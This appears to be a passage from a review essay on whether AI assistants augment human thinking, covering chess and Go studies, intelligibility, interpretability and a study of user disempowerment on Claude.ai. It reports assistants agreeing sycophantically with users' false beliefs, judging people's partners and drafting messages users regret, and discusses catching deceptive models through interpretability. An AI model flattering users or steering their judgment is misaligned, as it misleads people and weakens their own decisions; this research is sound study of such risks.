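This result is encouraging for the view that the person's own thinking must change. The knowledge was implicit in a model, like the rule about the hole in the A, and some people seem to have learned part of it and then used it without the machine. But Schut and colleagues rightly call the study a proof of concept. There were so few puzzles that a couple of easy ones in the final round could account for most of a player's gain. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. The eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which would make the result much less certain.

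The study also had no control group of players. For comparison, the researchers also trained the machine student on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions instead of the selected ones. So the players may have learned the particular concepts, or they may only have learned to look for the sort of odd move that AlphaZero plays. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who constantly search for unobvious ideas. They are probably right, but a comparison group would have settled the question. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with such groups, comparing useful explanations with empty ones and with none.

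*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* also reports that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then played a different one. They may have learned the idea without trusting it. The study did not test whether they still remembered it a month later or whether it helped them win games.

The history of Go offers evidence over a longer period. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much unsettled areas of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016, players left more of these areas unresolved at once, as the strongest programs do. Professionals train with these programs but play tournaments without them, so any change was in the players themselves. But the rise began after 2008, well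 before AlphaGo, and a historical trend can't show what caused it. Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to the first fairly strong Go programs. They also cite research that found professionals converging on fewer patterns, so players may have both learned new ideas and come to play more alike.

### Sarkar's tools for thought

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (2025), Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that AI should improve people's own thinking in office work too, although asking an assistant for help with a report is very different from studying a chess program's best lines for hours. He wants AI to "challenge, not obey", and worries that people who have it summarise their documents and draft their replies become "intellectual tourists" in their own work.

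He demonstrates this with a prototype and an invented user called Clara, who helps run a drinks company and has to write a proposal about sustainable packaging. The program, which has no chat box, summarises an industry report from an angle she selects, such as its findings about consumers, and she uses the summaries to decide which parts to read in full. As she reads, the program displays "provocations", which are criticisms, alternatives and counterarguments that she can reject. She builds the outline of her argument by hand, and the program turns it into prose.

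Sarkar concludes that Clara has written the document herself. That is generous as a description of the prose, but fair for the argument, since she has done more thinking than someone who uploads the report and asks for a proposal. But she may not think any differently the following week, because a tool can make people work harder on each document without giving them anything they carry over to the next. Sarkar calls the results of his team's studies promising, and he acknowledges their limits in his notes to the talk. In one study, provocations increased the range of people's ideas, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the research he cites on memory was still unpublished.

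### Useful help that teaches nothing

The obvious objection is that the view rules out too much. Licklider would have learned nothing from a program that converted the figures from his six experiments, but it would have saved him several hours on the comparison he cared about. It would be odd to deny that this would have augmented his thinking.

The philosopher John Danaher made a similar point against Krakauer in an article on the website of the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology. Danaher thinks much better with a notepad and pen. He never learns to do without them, as an abacus expert might learn to do without the abacus, but they don't compete with him either. He also argues that tools change which mental tasks people have to do. Someone with a to-do list no longer searches her memory, but she has to write the list, keep it and look at it. Whether that is a loss depends on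 what she does with the attention she has saved. Danaher accepts that AI may not turn out as well as writing did, since it might eventually take over the tasks that people would have moved on to.

Defenders of the view can reply that it matters which part of the work a person hands over. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) gives the example of two people who each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate a central argument. *Doom Researching* (2026) counts looking up a reference or converting a unit as augmentation, because the researcher still makes the judgments, even though she learns nothing from it. Carter and Nielsen themselves do not object to outsourcing mundane tasks.

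This reply is sensible, but it weakens the view. The view now requires augmenting help to change how people think only when the help is with thinking that matters for their purposes. Someone who wants a bold heading for a poster loses nothing by not knowing why the hole in the A stays open, but a trainee type designer is trying to learn this.

### Whether a conversation has anything to internalise

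Another objection applies specifically to conversational assistants. Photoshop's clone stamp does the same thing every time, so people can learn what it does and plan around it. An assistant may give different answers to the same question, and it offers the user essentially one operation, asking. A user could internalise that operation and learn only to ask more often.

But the stable element could be a pattern in the conversation. *Stop Writing for Me* (Kang, 2026) describes Actor's Note, an assistant for actors who keep a diary in the voice of their character. It refuses to write the diary, and instead asks three questions each day based on the script, the role and the stage of rehearsals. In a 14-day study, 29 actors kept diaries with the tool for one period and without it for another, in varying order. After they stopped using it, Kang asked how far they recalled its style of questioning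 or asked themselves similar questions. The average answer was 4.87 on a seven-point scale.

Kang calls this a high tendency and a lasting habit, which is too strong for a self-reported score less than one point above the middle of the scale. The score does suggest that some of the actors kept a way of questioning afterwards. Kang also argues that designers should judge such tools mainly by how people perform without them. Trials of unaided performance apply the same standard to other kinds of work.

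Koon (2025), in *Creating "Full-Stack" Hybrid Reasoning Systems that Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence*, proposes a broader approach in which "pre-conclusive" assistants would help people compare options, test hypotheses and consider the other side without supplying the final answer. Koon hopes people would pick up these habits while working on their own problems and use them later without AI. Koon also notes that courses in critical thinking have had inconsistent results, partly because students struggle to apply what they learned to unfamiliar problems. Unlike a course, an assistant can help when a real problem comes up, but its users would still have to apply what they learned to the next problem without it.

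A conversation can therefore give people something to internalise if it is designed to. The objection still applies to ordinary use of assistants, in which people ask for an answer and get one.

### Whether personalisation helps people learn

Good teachers adapt to their students, so personalisation ought to help. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they expected AlphaZero's ideas to be just within such players' reach. A weaker player might need a different kind of lesson, and an assistant that adapted to what its user already understood could provide a suitable one. Actor's Note adapted to the stage of rehearsal. Actors who used it early found it easier to get started, while those who used it later became more absorbed in their character's story.

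An assistant can adapt well only if it models the learner accurately. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor trained on feedback from simulated students. Competitive players rated its answers for accuracy, guidance and personalisation, but its effect on real students' play has not been tested. Advice can look well suited to a student without teaching that student much. Schut and colleagues faced a similar problem, because they selected concepts that a program could learn and did not yet know whether people could learn them too.

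Personalisation might also keep people from the ideas that would change their thinking most. Carter and Nielsen argue that powerful new ways of representing a subject often seem strange at first. At a workshop in 1948, the physicists Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman presented different methods for calculating how light and matter interact. Schwinger used conventional algebra and won immediate acclaim, while Feynman used diagrams and baffled his audience. Physicists later found Feynman's method more powerful. An assistant that had learned that the audience liked algebra would have shown them Schwinger's method instead of Feynman's.

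Carter and Nielsen therefore distrust "user-friendly" design, which usually means building an interface from familiar parts. Personalisation can go further by making an answer familiar to one particular person. Companies that judge assistants by what users prefer at the time also have a commercial reason to do this. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that such preferences tend to reward answers that save effort, and may reveal little about whether users' abilities grow or shrink.

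Whether personalised assistance changes a person's thinking depends largely on what the assistant adapts to. If its user model records what she doesn't yet understand, the assistant can pick an unfamiliar idea and explain it in terms she knows, whereas a model that mostly records what she likes will tend to lead to more of the same. The memory features of current assistants are closer to the second kind, since they store projects, preferences and personal facts. An assistant could also use a record of her past questions to work out what she misunderstands.

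### The job offer

On this view, the comparison of the two offers augments the woman's intelligence if she learns something from it that she can use again. She might learn to subtract the rent before comparing salaries, or to ask what she would learn from any job in two years. If she reads the comparison, agrees with it and forgets how it worked, she has received good advice but her thinking has not changed. The permissive view would count the comparison as augmentation either way.

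She learns nothing from being told only that she would regret moving. The assistant could have used the same records to point out that she was lonely in the winter after her last move and contented in the two summers since, and asked her what had changed. She might then start to distinguish between disliking a place and not yet knowing anybody there. Personalisation could help her most in this way, because no general guide to job offers contains that observation about her life.

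Having the assistant write the letter does not augment her thinking, whichever job she ought to take. If she has already decided, outsourcing the letter is harmless, and few defenders of the view would want her to write it herself for the exercise. If she hasn't decided, she loses a chance to learn something by writing it.

The view is less helpful when what the person learns is bad. Suppose that over two years of conversations an assistant has taught a user to treat every change as a risk to her mood. She has internalised a new concept, applies it without help and will keep it if she loses the assistant, so by both Krakauer's test and Carter and Nielsen's, taken literally, she has been augmented. Defenders would answer that they meant changes for the better. But she would be judging that with the concept the assistant gave her, and it would help her to know why the assistant kept returning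 to it.

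## The view that the assistant's goals and reasoning must be intelligible

Some writers hold that an assistant augments its user only if she can understand its goals and reasoning. They argue that a user whose assistant has taught her to fear change, for example, could judge that lesson better if she knew where it came from.

### The argument in steps

1. An assistant that selects what a person sees takes part in her reasoning.
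2. A person can own a conclusion only if she can examine what went into it.
3. So an assistant whose aims and reasons she cannot examine directs her thinking instead of extending it.

The claim about selection draws on a theory called System 0. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues use "System 0" for the layer of AI that processes information before either system starts. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist in the group, said in the Communications of the ACM article *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* that AI was giving people "a simplified version of the world", customised to their needs, for use in their decisions. A newspaper editor also selects information, but every reader gets the same paper and knows that it has an editor. When the woman with the job offer reads a comparison of salary, rent and training,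 the assistant has already selected what to compare, and she may not think about friends if it left them out.

Defenders can cite the philosopher Catherine Elgin in support of the claim about ownership. According to *Althea* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, Elgin holds that responsible judgment requires people to be the source of their own judgments, not just to receive correct conclusions from someone else. The intelligibility view is less demanding. It requires only that the woman have something to examine, because otherwise all she can do with a conclusion is accept or reject it. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, describe how people could unknowingly lose the ability to examine conclusions. An assistant always has an explanation to offer, so its users feel that they understand, but they can't audit the explanation if they don't know where it came from.

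In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) warn of "cognitive colonization". This occurs when a person relies on a system so habitually that she takes its judgments for her own, although they rest on criteria that outsiders have set, that she cannot see, and that she would reject if she could see them. They argue that this is worse than manipulation from outside, because the person finds no authority to refuse and no trick to spot.

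Their evidence for this is suggestive at best. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people diagnosed simulated patients with help from a biased AI system, then kept making its errors after they lost access to it. But someone who had learned from a mistaken textbook would also repeat its errors, and nobody would say the textbook had colonised her. Ganapini and colleagues acknowledge that colonisation is a theoretical construct, and Gutoreva and colleagues that System 0 still needs direct empirical validation.

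The argument also claims slightly too much. An opaque assistant could have aims that its user would gladly endorse, and by this definition it would not be colonising her. Opacity means only that she cannot tell whether the assistant is extending her thinking or directing it. That is still a serious problem, because whether she is augmented or captured then depends on somebody else's good behaviour.

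### Which step the critics reject

Some theorists deny that the assistant takes part in the person's reasoning. According to Ganapini and colleagues, Shaw and Nave's rival theory treats AI as an external reasoner that people consult, and Cassinadri treats it as part of the environment in which they think. These theories matter for the philosophy of mind but do little to weaken the case for intelligibility, because a comparison that omits friends changes what the woman considers whether or not her assistant is part of her reasoning.

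The claim about ownership is easier to attack. *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses using AI to enhance human intellect, includes the reply that relying on an adviser need not be a problem, even on important matters. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, points out that people are unaware of much of the categorising and inferring their own brains do. If owning a conclusion meant examining everything behind it, nobody would own any. Defenders have to make the more modest claim that a person must be able to examine the parts that matter when she has reason to. The woman should therefore be able to audit the answer about moving, even though she need not audit every answer.

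Other critics can accept both premises and say that assistants are already transparent enough. In *System 0* (2025), Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues list transparency among the conditions for cognitive extension that AI systems satisfy. Several of the same people complained about opacity a year later, but both claims can be true because "transparent" has two meanings. Wheeler explains that a hammer is transparent to a skilled carpenter because she stops noticing it, whereas a computer is transparent to an engineer who understands how it works. An assistant can easily be transparent in the first sense even if nobody who uses it understands how it works. The more smoothly it fits into the woman's day, the less often anything will prompt her to question it.

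### Four things an assistant can hide

A user might want to know what an assistant's goals are, who set them, why it gave a particular answer, and what it assumes about her. These questions overlap, since a complete explanation of an answer would mention the assistant's goals. But no user gets a complete explanation, and she can know any three of these things without knowing the fourth.

Suppose the woman knows which company set the assistant's aims, has read its profile of her, and has learned that its prediction of regret is based on what she wrote in her bad winter. She may still not know whether the assistant was trying to predict how she would feel in five years or to find the answer she would like best that evening.

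Or suppose the company truthfully tells her that the assistant aims at her long-term satisfaction, and shows her all 60 entries in her profile. She may still not know the reason for this particular answer, because she can't tell whether the prediction came from the entries about loneliness or the one about how much she hates packing.

The assistant can give her a good explanation without revealing what it assumes about her. It might tell her, correctly, that it gave most weight to research on people who live near their families. That would not tell her that it considers her devoted to her sister's children, or that it inferred this from her many questions about how to keep them quiet.

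Finally, she might be using the assistant through a staff wellbeing scheme. It tells her that it tries to help people thrive where they are, shows her its notes and explains its prediction. It doesn't tell her that her current employer chose that aim and would prefer not to have to replace her.

These gaps need different remedies. *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* distinguishes "outward" transparency, about how a system relates to its developers and users, from "functional" transparency, about its inner workings, and suggests that the outward kind may be easy to achieve. One honest sentence would be enough to tell the woman about her employer, but none is available to explain why a large neural network produced a prediction.

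However, she may not need to know how the network works. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Roughly, one thing causally explains another if changing only the first changes the second, or the chance of it. Someone who knows no electronics can still understand that a volume switch makes the music louder. By this standard, the woman could learn a lot by deleting the notes from that winter and asking again, preferably several times, since the assistant's answers vary anyway. If it no longer predicts regret, she knows how much the prediction depended on those notes.

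Vaassen was writing mainly about people whom algorithms evaluate, such as job applicants. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of weak references can get better ones, and Vaassen argues that even a reliable and fair algorithm undermines her autonomy if she can't find out why it rejected her. The woman wants to know whether to believe a prediction, not how to get a better one, but the same kind of explanation would help her.

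### Agentic interpretability

Because an assistant can talk, people can question it more directly than by deleting its notes. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should proactively help a person understand it over many turns of conversation. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, the LLM builds a mental model of the person, which helps her build a better mental model of the LLM.

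"Proactively" means that the model offers relevant information before the user knows to ask for it. The woman's assistant might volunteer that its prediction rests on four of the 24 months of messages. Over several turns, she can ask what would change the prediction, misunderstand the reply and ask again. The mental models have to be mutual because the assistant can't correct a misunderstanding it hasn't noticed. It might infer that she follows the arithmetic about rent but has mistaken a forecast for a fact. She might learn that it tends to give too much weight to whatever she said last. Kim and colleagues compare a model that has no picture of its user to one that people must keep reminding that they know no string theory and want only enough for casual conversation.

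Personalisation can therefore help make an assistant intelligible. The assistant could use its model of the woman to steer her, but it could also use that model to explain its goals and reasoning in terms she understands.

Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the "zone of proximal development", the tasks slightly beyond what someone can do alone but achievable with guidance. If a model could identify a particular person's zone, it could choose what to explain next. Their example builds on the work in which grandmasters learned new ideas from AlphaZero's moves. They imagine a conversational chess program teaching a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The program would introduce one unfamiliar concept, design puzzles around it, and answer the player's questions as she went.

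Such a concept may have no human name, so Kim and colleagues suggest giving it one through neologism learning, a method that adds a new word to the model's vocabulary. For example, "machine good" could stand for the model's standard for a good answer, which may differ from people's. People could then discuss that standard with the model without confusing it with the ordinary meaning of "good".

The woman could use a word like that. When her assistant predicts "regret", she thinks of looking back in ten years and wishing she had stayed. The assistant might be predicting something closer to complaining a lot in the first three months, which nearly everyone does after moving. If it called this "machine regret" and gave her examples, she might decide she could put up with it.

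Kim and colleagues would test whether she had understood the concept by giving her a new case, such as a friend's plan to move abroad, and asking her to predict whether the assistant would forecast machine regret. This is a sensible test because it doesn't depend on her feeling that she understands. But it measures whether she understands the assistant, and she could pass it without understanding the job any better.

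They illustrate the proposal with hypothetical examples, not experiments, and acknowledge its limits. The proposal needs a cooperative model. In 2025 they judged that most advanced models did not consistently deceive people in severe and overt ways, and they wanted researchers to use the time before that might change. A cooperative model may still be wrong about itself, because models have little insight into why they do some things well and others badly. They acknowledge that a model's picture of its user may also affect its behaviour in subtle, undesired ways.

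Interaction also makes the method less complete. A conversation follows the person's questions and the model's estimate of her needs, so it can miss something important that neither covers. If the woman never asks who pays for the assistant, for example, an otherwise excellent conversation could leave that out.

Explanations given in conversation are hard to evaluate because the person is part of the procedure, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". The person's replies determine what the model explains next, so two people who start with the same question may get quite different explanations, and researchers can't easily repeat a conversation with one thing changed. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people during development. That would be cheaper, but a simulated user's understanding is poor evidence that a real person would understand.

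*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulties more forcefully. It adds that a machine's fluent explanation of its answer may not reflect the computation that produced it, so a conversation can leave someone with a clear but false idea of how the machine works.

### What inspection can establish

In inspective interpretability, researchers study the model from outside, without relying on its cooperation. For example, they trace which parts of the network contribute to an answer, or alter its internal activity and observe what changes. Kim and colleagues recommend this for high-stakes work such as looking for deception or hidden goals. It also tends to produce something that other people can check, such as a list of the training examples that influenced an answer. For agentic interpretability, they suggest that the model write a summary of the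 conversation, which is a useful record but still relies on the model's own account.

Inspecting the network can provide evidence that a certain internal feature caused the prediction of regret, whatever the assistant says. Conversation can show that the woman can anticipate what her assistant will do. Neither method can replace the other, because she has no access to the network and probably couldn't interpret it if she did, while a researcher who finds the feature hasn't thereby helped her decide about the job. Neither method can establish who set the assistant's aims, because that is a fact about contracts and companies that somebody has to disclose.

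Kim and colleagues propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers would talk to a model while altering its internal activity, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with the researchers' changes. This might catch some lies, but it is a laboratory procedure.

Inspecting the model may not be enough either, because a personalised assistant also depends on stored memories. Zhu and colleagues argue that interpretability tools reveal little about which memories a system wrote, retrieved or ignored, and that an early error may surface only several steps later. In the woman's case, a program might have summarised her winter too gloomily two years ago. If the model then reasoned correctly from that summary, inspecting its reasoning would not reveal the error. The source lists under some assistants' answers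 help only partly.

### Brains, doctors and calculators

The main objection is that requiring AI to be intelligible seems to be a double standard, because people already get a great deal of help from things they don't understand. Few people know how a calculator finds a square root, for example. Vaassen reports two versions of this objection. Zerilli and colleagues note that we rely on judges and committees without knowing how their brains work, and London notes that doctors use treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.

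The objection succeeds against anyone who wants to see inside the network. When a hiring committee tells a rejected candidate that her references were unconvincing, nobody asks for scans of the members' brains. But she would have a legitimate grievance if the committee refused to give a reason. Applying the same standard to AI would require assistants to make their reasons intelligible at about this level, which is roughly what the view requires.

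People have reasons other than intelligibility to trust calculators, doctors and brains, and those reasons differ in each case. A calculator does one narrow task, and Ganapini and colleagues observe that it computes what the user asks and mostly leaves the direction to her. A doctor has training, a record, professional duties and, usually, a wish for the patient to get better. The patient also knows that she is deferring, and the doctor has not spent the previous two years choosing what she reads, as a personalised assistant might have.

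The brain is the hardest case for the intelligibility view, because people cannot inspect it and it takes part in every decision they make. Wheeler argues that smart machines call for more caution than the brain, because neural networks sometimes categorise things differently from people. In a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues, a network that had learned to recognise cars failed to recognise them in pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. Wheeler imagines a supermarket trolley that uses such a network to colour-code food by healthiness. A shopper who had stopped noticing the device would unknowingly follow its odd classifications and buy some unhealthy snacks.

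Wheeler proposes designing devices that people notice just enough to question, as a driver notices a road sign without having to stop. He cites a trolley attachment that used lights to show how far food had travelled, and a face to show how the shopper's choices compared with a social norm. Shoppers said it didn't disturb them, although it slowed them down, and they checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy. Wheeler takes the slowing as a sign that the device was open to critical assessment, but it seems more likely that the shoppers were assessing the food. They apparently accepted the device's standard and tried to meet it, as shoppers would also do if the device were badly calibrated.

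### What could replace intelligibility

A defender of opaque assistants can therefore point to four possible substitutes for intelligibility: a track record, accountability, a narrow function, and aims shared with the user.

Assistants' track records come mostly from other people's questions, which gives the woman reason to trust hers about rents but much less reason to trust its forecast of her own feelings. That forecast depends on a profile that nobody else has, and the company may have changed the underlying model since the assistant was last right about her. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further condition for extending the mind, alongside the usual ones of trustworthiness, reliability and accessibility. If maintainability includes being able to correct one's own aid, Otto's notebook meets the condition,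 whereas the woman can correct her profile but not the model that uses it.

It is harder to hold someone accountable for an assistant's mistakes than for a doctor's. Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems of AI agents keep detailed logs of how they reached a decision, and without such logs it is hard to show who was at fault for a bad one. The woman could get a second opinion, which Vaassen mentions as a way to hold opaque systems to account. She would do better to ask a friend who knows her than a second assistant, which might have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

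A general-purpose assistant has no narrow function, although some of its tasks are narrow. The woman can treat its subtraction of rent from salary like a calculator's output, and check it with a calculator, but she can't treat its choice of what to compare or its prediction of regret that way.

This leaves shared aims, which would matter most. If the assistant's aims for her matched her own, she could accept a good deal of opacity, as people do with old friends. But its aims are among the things she can't see. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants worried that people who think with AI become vulnerable to manipulation through developers' design choices. A company could reassure her by letting independent inspectors examine those choices. The aims would then be intelligible to the inspectors, though not to her. That may be enough,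 since most patients rely on doctors whose qualifications they have never checked themselves.

*AI as IA* concludes that human and AI advisers raise the same considerations of autonomy, since users can override either or consider the justification before they act. This is right in principle, but in practice the woman has better substitutes for understanding a human adviser's goals and reasoning than for understanding her assistant's, so the assistant must be more intelligible for her to be equally safe. She needs the most intelligibility for the prediction, some for the comparison and, if she has already decided to stay, hardly any for the letter.

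Even a completely intelligible assistant could do a user's thinking for her. Suppose it advises her to decline a job and discloses its aims, its reasons, its profile of her and who is paying. If she reads everything, finds nothing wrong and declines, she may have only checked the assistant's decision without making her own. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop, contrasts helping people reason forward to a solution with leaving them to reason backward from one that an AI system has produced. Intelligibility makes reasoning backward much easier, but it doesn't require people to reason forward from the question themselves.

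## The view that the user must remain the one who judges

Some writers hold that an assistant augments a person's intelligence only if the beliefs, values and choices she ends up with are her own. They think that someone who only checks the assistant's decision has skipped the part that matters, which is making the judgement herself.

A user's judgments can be her own even when other people have influenced them. She got the figures for rent from somebody, and quite possibly her idea of a good career from her parents. Defenders of this view therefore need to explain which kinds of influence leave a judgment hers and which do not.

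### Situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a definition that researchers can apply to real conversations. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgments are not authentic to her values;
3. her actions do not fit her values.

A conversation with an assistant disempowers her to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person in many situations, not passing preferences. They call the disempowerment "situational" because even people with few options, such as prisoners or seriously ill patients, can understand their situation and act on what matters to them.

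Their example is a man deciding whether to support a local building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or he might know about the species but, without noticing, come under pressure during the conversation to agree that economic needs come first. Or he might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but lack time and ask the assistant to write his public comment, which then fails to express his position. The first two can also happen in reverse, as when an assistant persuades someone that ordinary scrub is a precious forest.

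The man who asked for the comment could still have written a good one himself. Sharma and colleagues conclude that disempowerment depends on what happens to a person rather than on which abilities she has, so they don't count every loss of skill as disempowering. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered, because she doesn't need the stars to see the world accurately or to act on her values. She would be disempowered if she could no longer tell what mattered to her.

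They treat deference in the same way. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give another person authority over them. Whether this disempowers anyone depends on whether it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values.

The definition is therefore more permissive than the view that the user must remain the judge. If an assistant made all the woman's decisions, told her only true things and always chose what suited her values, she would not be situationally disempowered. Someone who studied the evidence alone and got it wrong would be disempowered to that extent, even though nobody else had judged for them.

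Sharma and colleagues supply the missing step. Drawing on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, they hold that each person has to discover her own values. The woman may have to weigh this job against this city before she knows how much she minds being lonely compared with being bored. If so, no assistant can read the answer from her profile, because part of the answer doesn't exist until she has done the weighing. This is a good argument about large choices but not about small ones, such as which takeaway to order.

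### What people ask Claude to decide

Sharma and colleagues used the definition to study about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four, including the lead author, work at Anthropic, so they had access to the data and a stake in the result.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment. They illustrate the difference with a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but the doctor does not disempower the patient by acting in what the patient considers her best interest. Similarly, a conversation in which a user asks Claude whether to leave her husband has disempowerment potential even if the answer is excellent.

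No researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. If an assistant helps a user clarify her values, for example, the potential for value distortion is "none". It is "severe" if she systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

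| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The drop in cases from moderate to severe is steepest for actions, probably because a severe rating requires a user to hand over many decisions in several areas of life. Someone who regularly hands over isolated important decisions is rated moderate.

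To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. Opus chose the same level in 74 per cent of them and came within one level in 96 per cent. The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a rater who always answered "mild" would come within one level of everything except "severe". The 50 conversations also included more severe cases than usual, so they can't be used to estimate how often Opus raises a false alarm about an ordinary one. If it wrongly rated even one conversation in 5,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, false alarms would make up about a quarter of the severe cases in that row. The rates could also be too low, because in a separate test the first model threw out about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

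The differences between subjects are large enough to remain even if the estimates contain a good deal of error. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those on software. In Anthropic's chart, education and career is also below 1 per cent. The woman's question about the job would look fairly safe if the classifier filed it under education and career, but much less safe if it filed the question under relationships and lifestyle because of the lonely winter.

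In the conversations that Opus flagged for distorted beliefs, Claude most often agreed too enthusiastically with something the user already suspected, such as one user's theory that relatives and intelligence agencies were spying on her. It also claimed precision about things nobody could know, but it seldom invented facts. For value judgments, Claude most often gave a verdict on somebody's character, such as calling a partner "toxic". For actions, it most often wrote a complete script, usually a message to a partner or relative. Users asked for these answers and rarely pushed back, and Anthropic concludes that they were giving up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along with it.

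Much of what the study found is therefore closer to replacement than to capture. Someone who asks "what do I say?" 50 times and sends each reply has let the assistant do the thinking, but the assistant isn't necessarily steering her. The agreement about the spies is a better candidate for capture, particularly if Claude agreed because its training had rewarded agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. In about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Typically, they had sent a message Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgments. They consider these figures a lower bound, because people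 may never realise what happened or may not tell Claude. That is probably right, but people can also regret a message that did fit their values. A man who sends an honest message, gets a cruel reply and wishes he had kept quiet has not necessarily acted against his values.

Moderate and severe potential seems to have become more common. Because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a time, Sharma and colleagues measured the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of flagged conversations rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Personal subjects became more common over the year, but the share also rose within those subjects, so the change of subject can't fully explain the rise.

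The rise roughly coincided with the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model alone would probably have produced a sudden jump. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or the models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complained about them and personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. In that case the trend would reflect who rates conversations more than what happens to users. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

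The study also examined each conversation separately. The woman's two years with her assistant would have appeared as hundreds of unconnected chats, most of them harmless. If personalisation disempowers people gradually, this method would mostly miss it.

### Training on approval

Companies train assistants partly on human ratings. People compare answers, a second program called a preference model learns to predict which ones they like, and the company adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well. Companies could easily use these ratings to prevent an assistant from distorting users' judgment if users could tell it was happening and disliked it, but the ratings mostly record what somebody thought of an answer soon after reading it.

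For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it than to conversations in general. Users who had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it gave below-average ratings, as one would expect, since regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them gave above-average ratings.

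So a company can use ratings to find harm that users notice, though users may also give high ratings to conversations that harm them in ways they don't notice. But the ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those people would have rated a different answer. They may have liked the flagged conversations because Claude was warm and attentive.

Sharma and colleagues therefore directly tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 artificial prompts meant to get an assistant to take over the user's judgment. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, disempowering answers should have become more common among the picks if the model favoured them, and rarer if it scored them low. Their share did not change much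 in either direction.

On this evidence, ordinary training neither causes the problem nor cures it. However, the program that graded the answers was unreliable. It sometimes graded two answers with identical advice differently because one of them added a phrase like "but you know best". A company that trained an assistant to get high grades from this program might get one that made all its users' decisions while telling them the decisions were theirs.

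The clearest evidence that approval rewards the wrong thing concerns sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but on average the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

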